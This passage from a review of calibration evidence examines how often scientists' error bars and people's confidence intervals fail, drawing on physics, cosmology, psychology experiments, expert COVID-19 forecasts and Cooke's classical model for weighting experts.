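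For large disagreements, the share of pairs that differ by more than z falls in proportion to 1/z^ν. With two degrees of freedom (ν = 2), a disagreement twice as large is only about four times as rare. In the nuclear data, 3.3% of pairs differ by more than five combined uncertainties and 0.9% by more than ten. Under a normal distribution, differences beyond ten would be about 40 million billion times as rare as differences beyond five. When ν is two or less, the distribution has no finite standard deviation, so the rule that averaging n results reduces the uncertainty by a factor of √n is no longer justified.

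The center of the distribution looks much better. The fitted σ should be 1, and it was 0.9 for nuclear physics, 1.05 for particle physics and 1.2 for medicine. Scientists in these fields judged the size of an ordinary error fairly well but misjudged how often errors would be several times larger. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same factor would not fix this, because it widens the whole curve without changing the shape of its tails.

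To explain the small number of degrees of freedom, Bailey considered how researchers look for hidden faults. They repeat a measurement under different conditions and investigate when the results disagree by more than expected. A fault survives if it affects all the checks alike or happens not to show. In his model, the degrees of freedom depend mainly on the number of independent checks, and values of two or three imply only a few. For example, NIST published half-lives for several radioactive substances that disagreed with other laboratories' values for years. The cause was a ring that held the samples in position, which had been slipping slowly over 35 years. Repeating the measurement with the same ring could not expose the fault.

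### Blind comparisons between laboratories

A preference among journals for surprising results is unlikely to explain these outliers. The comparisons between laboratories are the best test of this, because the participants know neither the expected value nor each other's results, and so have no answer to aim for. These comparisons produced the heaviest tails in the study. Selection by journals would also have to be implausibly severe. If errors were normal, a journal would have to reject well over a million results for each one it published with an error of five standard uncertainties. Out-of-date methods don't explain the outliers either, since 93% of these data were less than 16 years old.

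Some of the participants were careless. In a test on radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31, an error of some 170,000 stated uncertainties. University and commercial laboratories took part as well as national ones, and not all of them specialise in precise measurement. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreements in comparisons of national standards, where the participants were the institutes that maintain each country's units. In those comparisons, 6.2% of pairs differed by more than five combined uncertainties. Bailey also cites a separate analysis by Thompson and Ellison of 28 such comparisons, in six of which the results scattered more than five times as widely as the stated uncertainties implied.

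### Laboratories and experiments with sound error bars

The heavy tails are not universal. Bailey looked separately at the national laboratories of Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and France, the six that had contributed most to comparisons of physical standards such as length, mass and electrical units. The curve fitted to their 575 measurements has about ten degrees of freedom and puts 95% of the differences within 2.0 combined uncertainties, almost exactly what the normal distribution predicts.

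The same six laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis. When they measured things like mercury in salmon or chromium in steel, the fit gave about two degrees of freedom and put 95% of the differences within nearly six combined uncertainties. Skill and resources therefore can't fully explain their success with physical standards. Chemists have to extract the substance from a complicated sample before measuring it, which adds steps where errors can occur. In a comparison of pollutants in sediment, for example, the result from Germany's materials-testing institute was many standard uncertainties away from the others. The institute later traced this to contamination during sample preparation.

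Newer measurements of stable particles also had lighter tails, with 7.6 degrees of freedom for those made since 2000, against 3.5 for stable particles as a whole. More than a third of the newer measurements came from two very similar experiments, BaBar and Belle, so shared methods might have made the results agree. Bailey found no significant difference between these two experiments and the rest, but he could not tell whether physicists had become better at judging their uncertainties or the newer measurements were less independent. In most other fields, leaving out results from before 2000 did not make the tails lighter.

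The newest check comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where two teams, ATLAS and CMS, search for undiscovered particles. When a search finds nothing, the team publishes an upper limit on how often the particle could be produced, along with an inner and an outer band. Readers take these bands to contain the observed limit 68.3% and 95.4% of the time if no such particle exists. Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, read the limits and bands from nearly 400 plots in 55 publications from 2020 to 2025. For CMS, 66.1% of the limits fell inside the inner band and 95.3% inside the outer one, both close to the expected rates. For ATLAS, the figures were 73.3% and 99.2%, so the outer band was too wide.

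Wide bands can have causes other than excessive caution. In simulations, Sahin and Özcan found that 92% of limits fall inside the inner band when a search expects only one background event, because events come in whole numbers. Some bands are also calculated after fitting the data, so they partly follow the result they are supposed to predict. Sahin and Özcan think the best explanation for ATLAS is a combination of small numbers of events and bands wider than the actual spread.

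To estimate their own uncertainties, they resampled whole publications instead of counting every point as independent, because results in one publication share data and methods. This made the inner-band uncertainties three to nine times larger than a simple count would have. The inner-band figure for ATLAS, 73.3 ± 7.6%, is compatible with the ideal, but the outer-band figure, 99.2 ± 0.4%, is not. In an earlier study, from 2019, the CMS inner band looked too wide, while the ATLAS one was about right.

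### Error bars that may have been too wide

An earlier collider study, *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches* (Nachman and Rudelius, 2012), found stronger signs of excessive caution. It examined 137 searches for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle. For each search, Nachman and Rudelius calculated the probability of seeing at least as many events as the experimenters saw if only known physics was at work. If the uncertainties were sound, these probabilities would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from an adjustment for small counts. Too many fell in the middle and too few at the ends, as would happen if physicists had overstated their uncertainties. Nachman and Rudelius considered overstatement the most probable cause, but warned that they had chosen their tests of the cause after seeing the distribution.

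The next batch of data did not repeat the pattern exactly. *A Meta-analysis of the 8 TeV ATLAS and CMS SUSY Searches* (Nachman and Rudelius, 2014) found that high counts occurred about as often as expected, but very low counts were too rare, significantly so for CMS. Excessive uncertainties should make both rare. Nachman and Rudelius could not determine whether the cause was errors with an unusually shaped distribution, a biased method that underestimated the background, or new particles.

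Error bars in cosmology became more accurate after 2000. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (Croft and Dailey, 2011) compared 637 measurements published between 1990 and 2010 with later values based mainly on WMAP, a satellite that mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang. Of these measurements, 19% were more than two standard uncertainties from the later values, and a few were eight or ten away. The average distance was close to 2 standard uncertainties before 2000 and about 1 in later years. If errors are normally distributed, accurate error bars should give an average of 0.80, not the 1 that Croft and Dailey used as their standard. The early error bars were therefore too small by a factor of about 2.5, and the later ones were still about 20% too small.

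By contrast, measurements of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, agreed more closely than their error bars implied. Of 28 recent values for its density, only two were more than one standard uncertainty from the reference value, where nine would be normal. Recent measurements based on exploding stars (supernovae) had error bars about three times too wide by Croft and Dailey's benchmark, or 2.4 times by the corrected one. Croft and Dailey suggest that cosmologists either overstated their errors or, perhaps without realising it, favoured results close to the expected value. In the second case, the error bars might be right and the values less independent than they seem. The reference value also draws on some of the same measurements, as happens with successive adjustments of the physical constants.

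Pantheon+, a large catalogue of supernova distances, is a clearer case of overstated uncertainty. *An Analysis of Variance of the Pantheon+ Dataset* (2022) found that the catalogue's uncertainties must be multiplied by 0.93 to match the actual scatter. The compilers had first adjusted the statistical uncertainties until they accounted for all the scatter, and then added an allowance for systematic error. Although careful, this procedure counted some of the uncertainty twice. The excess is only about 7%, which is small compared with the errors in the other direction.

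### The Hubble constant

Measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, have continued to disagree by more than their stated uncertainties predict. In *The Hubble Tension Survey*, Wang, López-Corredoira and Wei (2023) gathered 216 values published from 2012 to 2022. They divided each value's distance from the weighted average by its standard uncertainty, squared the results and added them up. The total should have been about 215, but it was 516. Twenty-seven values were more than 2.4 standard uncertainties from the average, while a normal distribution predicts three or four.

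The Hubble constant values form two groups, one near 67 and one near 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec. When Wang and colleagues divided them at 71, the excess scatter disappeared. The upper group of 98 values had a chi-squared total of only 30, which taken alone would mean its error bars were almost twice as wide as they should be. But splitting a set of numbers in the middle always reduces the scatter in each half, and many of the measurements share data, so the agreement within each group is weaker than it looks.

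They conclude that most of the conflict comes from underestimated systematic errors, but it could also come from a flaw in the standard model of cosmology. The lower value of the Hubble constant, from the Big Bang's afterglow, depends on that model, while the higher one comes from distances to nearby galaxies. If the model is wrong, both teams may have measured correctly and stated sound uncertainties.

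Some cosmologists would object that old errors have little bearing on the present dispute, because they now know what caused them and have taken care to avoid them. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) replies that the leading specialists of the 1970s were just as confident. That is a fair warning, but it can't show that today's error bars are wrong, and Croft and Dailey's data suggest that error bars on the Hubble constant had become realistic by 2010.

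### Agreement and distance from the truth

If two measurements of the same quantity differ by far more than their uncertainties allow, at least one error bar is very probably too small, but the difference does not show which one. The share of pairs that disagree can also differ from the share of measurements that are wrong. For example, if one of ten laboratories is far off and the other nine are right, nine of the 45 pairs (20%) disagree, although only 10% of the laboratories are wrong.

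Agreement is even less informative, because subtracting two laboratories' results cancels any error they share. Suppose each laboratory's own errors match its stated uncertainty of 1 unit, but a faulty correction that all of them use adds 3 units to every result. Pairs of results will agree as often as expected from the stated uncertainties, but only about 15% of the laboratories' 95% intervals will contain the true value. Pairwise comparison can therefore reveal overconfidence but can't rule it out, which is why Bailey regards his tails as a lower limit.

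There is direct evidence that physics results influence one another. Bailey found that two physics measurements agree better if they were published at about the same time, but found no such pattern in the medical data. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes particle measurements that cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. An astronomer has many chances to move towards an accepted figure without cheating. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007), which discusses the distance to a neighbouring galaxy, lists the choice of input data, corrections, cuts and assumptions, and adds that someone with a discordant result may not submit it.

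The same caution applies to the good record of the six national laboratories. They regularly compare results and share methods, which helps them find mistakes but could also lead them to make the same ones. Bailey notes that work on redefining the kilogram, which included a new method of counting silicon atoms, exposed inconsistencies with earlier measurements. In one comparison of length standards, the organisers did not publish the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". This doubt applies less to the collider bands, because they are predictions that the experimenters compare with what the detector records. But the bands test only whether the experimenters can predict the result of a search when there is nothing new to find.

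### What goes with good error bars

The fields with good records share some practices. Leading laboratories measure physical standards by well-understood methods and compare results often enough to learn when they are wrong. Collider teams follow common statistical rules, widely use blind analysis, and usually check their background estimates against data from regions where they expect no new particles. In cosmology, how realistic the error bars were depended more on the method of measurement than on the date. Measurements from the Big Bang's afterglow had realistic error bars throughout the two decades that Croft and Dailey studied. Those from galaxy clusters became realistic after the 1990s, and those from the motions of galaxies were on average too confident by a factor of about two.

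The most precise measurements seem especially prone to understated errors. Bailey split nuclear lifetime measurements into those with a stated uncertainty below 0.5% of the value and those that were less precise. The central width σ was 1.9 for the more precise group and 1.0 for the other, so physicists who claimed the highest precision understated even their ordinary errors by nearly half. A new instrument that reduces the known errors also makes smaller unknown ones matter, and Bailey expects frontier measurements to remain heavy-tailed.

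Neither the importance of a quantity nor the number of times scientists have measured it protects against large disagreements. Quantities with ten or more measurements had tails about as heavy as the rest. Researchers' standing may not help much either. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, the original researchers' experience and expertise did not significantly predict which results would hold up. Even in Bailey's best case, with about ten degrees of freedom, roughly one result in a thousand would be wrong by more than five standard uncertainties, about a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution.

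## Experiments on how people set intervals

A measurement in physics can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with judgement, such as a slipping sample holder. Psychologists can study the judgement separately by asking people for an interval around a quantity whose value the researchers already know, such as the population of a country, and counting how often the intervals contain the true value. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the question, and see whether the intervals become wider or narrower.

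### Alpert and Raiffa's students

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa described the best-known experiment of this kind in a 1969 draft that circulated unpublished for years. Their first subjects were Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each quantity, a student gave a middle value, two quartiles (values that should enclose the truth half the time) and two extremes. One group's extremes marked the ends of a 98% interval. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 46% of this group's 880 intervals missed the true value, when 2% should have.

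Other students gave 99.8% intervals. Only 0.2% of these should have missed the true value, but 40% of 500 did. When Alpert and Raiffa asked for the minimum and maximum possible values, 47% missed, and when they asked for "astonishingly" low and high values, 38% did. The miss rate therefore hardly depended on how much certainty they asked for. The students missed 23 times as often as they should have at 98% confidence, and 200 times as often at 99.8% confidence. Their quartiles also enclosed only about a third of the true values instead of half.

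Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Three more groups answered ten questions, received a long report on their results with a plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and answered ten new questions. In two of the groups, misses fell from 39% to 23% of 1,670 intervals. In the third, which included students from other departments, they fell from 21% to 9% of 600. Across all three groups, the miss rate fell from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the ideal rate.

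### Other tasks and other people

The table gives results for 98% intervals from other experiments in the same review.

| People and task | Intervals | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 37 graduate students, 55 quantities each | 2,035 | 47% |
| 31 people, 14 quantities such as the consumer price index, with past figures supplied | 414 | 42% |
| 22 students estimating proportions within a group, first day | 396 | 39% |
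| The same students, fourth day | 396 | 12% |
| Estimates of how a group had answered a questionnaire, five values per question | 400 | 10% |
| The same kind of question, seven values | 520 | 7% |

The sample sizes make these rates look more precise than they are. The 2,035 intervals in the first row come from only 37 people and 55 questions, so one misleading question could produce 37 misses. The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of question. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten questions were about how a group had answered a questionnaire, and their students missed only 17% of the time on those two.

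Information did not always help people set better intervals. The people in the second row had the past figures in front of them, and for 11 of the 14 questions they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their intervals. In a simulated factory, by contrast, students knew more about nearer events and set much better intervals for them. They missed 32% of the time when they predicted events three days ahead and 7% when they predicted one day ahead. But they did not improve over the 17 simulated days.

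Morgan and Henrion compiled a similar table for their 1990 book *Uncertainty*, using experiments on well-known quantities such as the distance between two places. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US government's climate research programme, reproduces the table. The surprise indices range from 5% to 50%, and the quartiles typically enclosed 20 to 40% of true values instead of half. The table is only partly independent confirmation, because Morgan and Henrion took some of their data from a later version of the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

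### How the question changes the answer

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for 80% intervals in several ways. When they asked for a single range, the share of intervals containing the truth was about 40 percentage points too low. When they asked separately for a low, a middle and a high value, the shortfall was under 20 points. They suggest that each separate question prompts people to search their memory for new evidence, whereas people asked for a range can search once and stop.

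Experimenters can also choose the values and ask people for probabilities, for example the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, intervals calculated from such answers missed the true value 5% of the time, compared with 34% when people supplied the values. Some of this improvement may arise because the experimenters' values give people a hint about the plausible range.

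The order of the estimates also matters. In one experiment, misses fell from 16% to 8% when people gave the middle values before the extremes. Advice to check one's work can backfire. The 37 graduate students were told to make sure their quartiles enclosed half the probability, and most of those who checked moved them closer together.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found that asking people to spread probability over a full set of possible answers improved their calibration. Hu and Simmons (2023) explain that there was good reason to expect this, because most successful remedies for overconfidence make people consider alternatives to their favoured answer. But in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) found that when people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, giving a full distribution usually made them more overconfident, seemingly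 by reinforcing what they already believed. These experiments measured confidence in a single prediction, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result about intervals.

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on how it measures confidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found that older people were more certain of their judgements when they stated probabilities, but not when they gave intervals.

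### Practice, feedback and weather forecasters

Several days of practice with detailed feedback helped more than Alpert and Raiffa's single session. The 22 students in the table reduced their misses from 39% to 12% in four sessions. When they used a different technique, expressing their knowledge as an imaginary sample, their misses fell from 50% to 6%. Two other groups practised for five or six sessions and improved less, from 32% to 20% and from 46% to 24%. Offering course credit for good answers made no difference.

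It is less clear that such skills carry over to new tasks. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people up to 11 sessions of feedback on general-knowledge questions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had needed no training on some of the tasks.

People who know about overconfidence can overcorrect for it. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), eight calibration researchers, including the two authors, answered 500 two-choice questions. They were right 75% of the time but gave an average probability of only 68%, and all eight were underconfident. Twelve untrained people were right 68% of the time and gave an average of 74%. The researchers were no better calibrated overall, but they were better at telling hard questions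 from easy ones. When accuracy rose by ten points on easier questions, their confidence rose by six points and the untrained group's by less than four, when ideally it would have risen by ten. A fixed correction cannot solve this problem, because it lowers confidence on easy questions that did not need it.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler asked American forecasters for 75% intervals for the next day's highest temperature, which should miss 25% of the time. In one experiment 27% of 132 intervals missed, and in another 21% of 432 did. The forecasters predicted the same quantity every day, learned the answer within a day or so, and had used probabilities at work for years. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell which of these conditions mattered. Good calibration on tomorrow's temperature evidently does not guarantee good calibration on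 a similar task. Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which 28 participants divided probability among ranges of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and they estimated that 30% of the true values fell outside the implied 98% intervals.

### How much of the effect is an artefact

Critics have argued that the experiments create much of the overconfidence. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed the choice of questions. People answer from cues that usually work, such as the rule that a city with a famous football team is large. Experimenters who want interesting questions tend to pick ones where these cues fail. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger, people's confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly. On a conventional set of general-knowledge questions,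 the same people were overconfident by about 14 percentage points.

This is a strong argument about questions with two answers, but it does not explain the overconfidence in intervals. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) drew questions at random from many topics and found little overconfidence on two-answer questions but a great deal in intervals. Their paper is one of three that Moore and Healy (2008) cite for the finding that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

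Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed to random error in judgement as a source of apparent overconfidence. Suppose a person's stated probabilities vary randomly around well-calibrated values. Some answers will be marked 95% only because of an upward error, so fewer than 95% of the answers marked 95% will be right. The person looks overconfident although the errors favour neither direction. Random error has a similar effect on intervals. Suppose a person's 80% intervals are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If estimation errors are normally distributed, the narrow intervals contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%. The average is about 71%, so inconsistency alone produces nine points of overconfidence.

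Soll and Klayman tested this explanation by comparing the average width of the intervals with the average size of the errors, so that variation in width would largely cancel out. Inconsistent widths explained some of the misses, but the main cause was that intervals were too narrow on average, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow contains the truth 39% of the time, which is close to the worst results they observed.

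Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, offered a more charitable account of why intervals are narrow. In their model, people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Suppose someone asked about the population of an unfamiliar country recalls four comparable countries and answers with the range from the smallest to the largest. The new country is equally likely to hold any of the five ranks by population, so the range has a coverage of only 60%, even though it includes every case the person recalled. A proportion calculated from a small sample, by contrast, is right on average. The model therefore explains why people do better when they judge the probability of a given range than when they produce a range themselves.

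This account explains the narrow intervals without assuming that people are vain or careless, but anyone who relies on the intervals will still be surprised too often. The explanation matters mainly for the remedy, because it favours asking people about probabilities over telling them to be humble. Choosing questions at random removes nearly all the overconfidence from two-answer tests, but 90% intervals still contain the true value less than 50% of the time. Better ways of asking remove more than half of the remaining overconfidence. In the most careful recent experiments, which used random questions and asked for probabilities, about 10 to 13 percentage points of overconfidence remained.

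### People know that they don't know

In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) report experiments that asked people about everyday matters such as incomes, house prices and commuting times in randomly chosen American cities. A good answer about commuting times, for example, has to allow for both the variation between people and the respondent's possible error about what is typical in that city.

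In one experiment, 960 people who had passed a short mathematics test answered one of two questions about a set of five ranges. Half estimated the share of people in the most common range, whichever it was. For commuting times, they gave 43.0% on average, and the true figure was 43.4%. The other half picked the range they thought most common and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person fell in it. For commuting times, they gave 41.2%, but the ranges they picked held 25.7% of workers. Across all six topics, the second group estimated 41.0%, and the true figure was 28.0%. Participants judged how much people vary quite well but made almost no net allowance for the chance that they had picked the wrong range.

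Participants were aware of the problem. Those who felt unsure of their choice rightly gave lower probabilities, but those who felt confident gave higher ones, which cancelled the reduction in the average. Even someone certain of having chosen the most common range should give a probability no higher than the share in that range, and anyone in doubt should go lower. In an earlier experiment, Soll and colleagues told some participants the true median. Their answers became more accurate but no narrower, so overconfidence fell from about 11 points to 8. Participants who weren't told the median had not widened their distributions to allow for their uncertainty about it.

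This result complicates a comparison between people and language models planned in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026). The comparison counts a reported distribution as too certain if it is narrower than the true one. That measure would miss most of the error in the commuting experiment, because people can match the true spread and still center their distribution on the wrong value.

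In an experiment reported in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020), 446 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. On average they thought they had a 66% chance of being within ten pounds, but they were right 36% of the time. People who were confident and wrong reported more surprise. In a second experiment, 115 people gave 50% intervals for weights and for numbered bingo balls, and learned the answer after each one. They widened their intervals after a miss, but their reported surprise did not predict any further loss of confidence. Moore and Schatz regard this as a failure of surprise to serve its purpose. That is a little harsh, since their analysis already accounted for whether the previous answer was wrong, and being wrong did have an effect.

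The 50% intervals in that experiment were too wide, containing the truth 66% of the time for the bingo balls and 69% for the weights. Moore and Schatz cite evidence that people make 50% intervals about as wide as 98% intervals, which fits Alpert and Raiffa's finding that asking for more certainty hardly changed the intervals people gave. If so, overconfidence depends partly on the confidence level requested and is worst at the highest levels.

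People also learn little from experience because a single miss proves almost nothing and few people keep count of their misses. Moore and Schatz point to hindsight bias as well, the tendency to remember an outcome as more predictable than it was. Asking people to think about what they are missing seems to work better than experience. *Known Unknowns* (2015) found that people who listed what they did not know before judging their confidence were less overconfident.

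### From trivia to months of professional work

The miss rates above are poor estimates of how often a safety analyst will be wrong. Participants in these experiments usually spend a minute or so on a question, alone and without looking anything up, while an analyst may spend months on one, with colleagues, data and reviewers. Overconfidence also varies with the difficulty of the question, its wording and the confidence level, so no experiment on trivia can show how overconfident a professional will be on their own problem.

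Some of the results are more likely to apply to professionals, who also have to turn what they know into a stated interval. More information improved accuracy in several experiments, but people did not reliably adjust the width of their intervals to match what they knew. An evaluator who correctly calculates the sampling error of a test score, but adds nothing for doubt about the test itself, makes the mistake that Soll and colleagues observed. There is also little reason to think that responsible positions protect people from overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) documents it in more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian security officials. Experts' estimates in their own fields are a more direct test.

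Professionals also seldom have the weather forecasters' advantages. Someone who estimates the probability of a rare accident may never learn how good the estimate was, and the judgements in one analysis often rest on the same assumptions. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) proved that without feedback, people can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a coin is biased to land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and nobody knows which. The right probability for each toss is 50%, but after a hundred tosses the share of heads will be near 90% or near 10%. Similarly, a reasonable analyst whose twenty estimates all rest on one doubtful assumption may be right about nearly all of them or wrong about nearly all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein doubted that this undermined the evidence of widespread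 overconfidence, but they thought that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

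## Expert estimates checked against known answers

In the 1970s Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave bounds that should have had a 50% chance of enclosing the true height. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that none of the seven intervals enclosed the true height. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

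But all seven were predicting the same event, so one misleading fact about that clay could have made all of them wrong. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a review of risk analysis for large earthworks, traces such shared errors partly to bias in soil tests and in the formulas that convert test readings into soil properties. The scatter in the test data does not reveal this bias, and it can also overstate how much the soil really varies. Measured soil properties often have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean or more, but some of that variation comes from the testing. If all of it were real, structures would fail far more often than they do. The lecturer still considers experts systematically overconfident.

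Experts can also fail to notice what is missing from an analysis. Slovic and colleagues showed professional car mechanics, averaging about 15 years of experience, a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Thirteen mechanics saw the full diagram and attributed 6% of failures to "other problems". Another 16 saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which the first group had blamed for 38% of failures. The second group should therefore have put about 44% under "other problems", but they put 21.5%. The groups were small, but the result bears on any claim in a safety case that a list of dangers is complete.

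### Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter ran a larger test, published in 2021 as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* They surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. Everyone gave 75% intervals for the values of four quantities at the end of the year. The table shows how often those intervals contained the true value. The middle group is the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test.

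| Question | Experts | Numerate lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Across the four questions, 44% of the experts' 402 intervals contained the answer, compared with 12% of the public's 6,801. Expertise helped a great deal, but the experts' coverage was still 31 percentage points below the intended 75%. Their median forecast was 30,000 British deaths, and the official count was 75,346.

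The four questions are not independent tests. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing the deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so anyone who was right about the rate but expected too few deaths was bound to expect too few infections. Only the number of deaths was a direct count. The other three answers depend on estimates that a team at Imperial College London made in October 2020. The experts were volunteers from social media who gave quick answers, so they resemble a specialist speaking to a journalist more than a committee that spends weeks on a forecast.

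Asking better questions reduces experts' overconfidence, as it does for students in the laboratory. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then rated their confidence in the interval. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. The estimated overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 3.5 to 20.3, so the remaining overconfidence could be small or considerable.

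### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

These studies show that experts are often overconfident, but someone who needs an estimate now must still decide which experts to rely on. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this that he called the classical model. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works and how well it has performed.

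The analyst begins with seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them later, but the experts do not know them when they respond. An expert typically gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each seed question and for each target question, which is one the study is meant to answer. These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

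The calibration score compares those percentages with what happened. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i and pᵢ is the share that should have, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

With N seed questions, the analyst calculates 2N × I and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least that large by chance. This probability is the calibration score, which is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a bad one.

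An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, with a little room at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over that range. For each question it is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of the range in the i-th interval marked off by the expert's percentiles. The analyst averages this over the questions, then weights each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores. The analyst can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, chosen to give the combined estimate the best score.

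Suppose two experts each give 90% intervals for ten seed questions. On each question, the narrow expert's interval covers the middle 20% of the range and the wide expert's covers the middle 60%.

| | Narrow expert | Wide expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 3 | 4 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95th | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.014 | 0.83 |
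| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product of the scores | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| Weight | 8% | 92% |

For the narrow expert, the mismatch is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.53.

Multiplying by 20 gives 10.6, and a calibrated expert would reach that value only 1.4% of the time. The information score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15, five times the wide expert's. That advantage is far too small to offset a calibration score about sixty times lower.

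Suppose the same two experts answer a target question, with intervals of the same widths. The narrow expert gives a 90% probability that the answer lies in the middle fifth of the range, and the wide expert gives 30%. The average is 60% with equal weights and 35% with the weights in the table. A cutoff at a calibration score of 0.05 would exclude the narrow expert, leaving the wide expert's 30%.

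Ten questions are enough to show that this expert's intervals are too narrow, but not enough to detect the problem in a slightly better expert. If four answers fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, two on each side, and three fall in each of the middle ranges, the calibration score is 0.10. That passes the usual 5% test, although the intervals missed four times as often as they should have. Intervals that are too wide are even harder to detect from calibration alone. If all ten answers fall inside the intervals, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55.

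### The record of professional panels

By 2006 analysts had used the model in 45 studies under contract, with panels of 4 to 77 experts. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 more studies, which were done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. These newer panels had 324 places for experts in total, and each panel answered between 7 and 17 seed questions. The studies covered subjects including ice sheets, arsenic and the spread of Asian carp to Lake Erie.

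Even the best expert on a panel, the one with the highest product of scores, failed the 5% calibration test in 7 of the 33 studies. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Since no score can exceed 1, the worst expert on a typical panel scored around one in a million or less. With so few questions, a score that low requires many true answers to fall outside the expert's 90% intervals, and excessive caution can't produce it.

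Combining the experts' estimates helped much more than one might expect from these individual scores. The table shows how many of the 33 panels failed the same test under each method. All the seed questions were used both to set any weights and to check the result.

| Estimate | Panels that failed |
|---|---|
| Best single expert | 7 |
| Average of the experts' distributions, equal weights | 1 |
| Average of the experts' distributions, performance weights | 2 |
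| Average of the experts' percentiles | 18 |

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on all but one of the 33 panels, typically by a factor of 3.4, when the score was the product of calibration and information. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke ran a fairer check, cross-validation, by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest, for every possible division of the questions. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting did better on 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Its typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.4. When only 20% were used, it did better on 19 panels, which could easily be chance.

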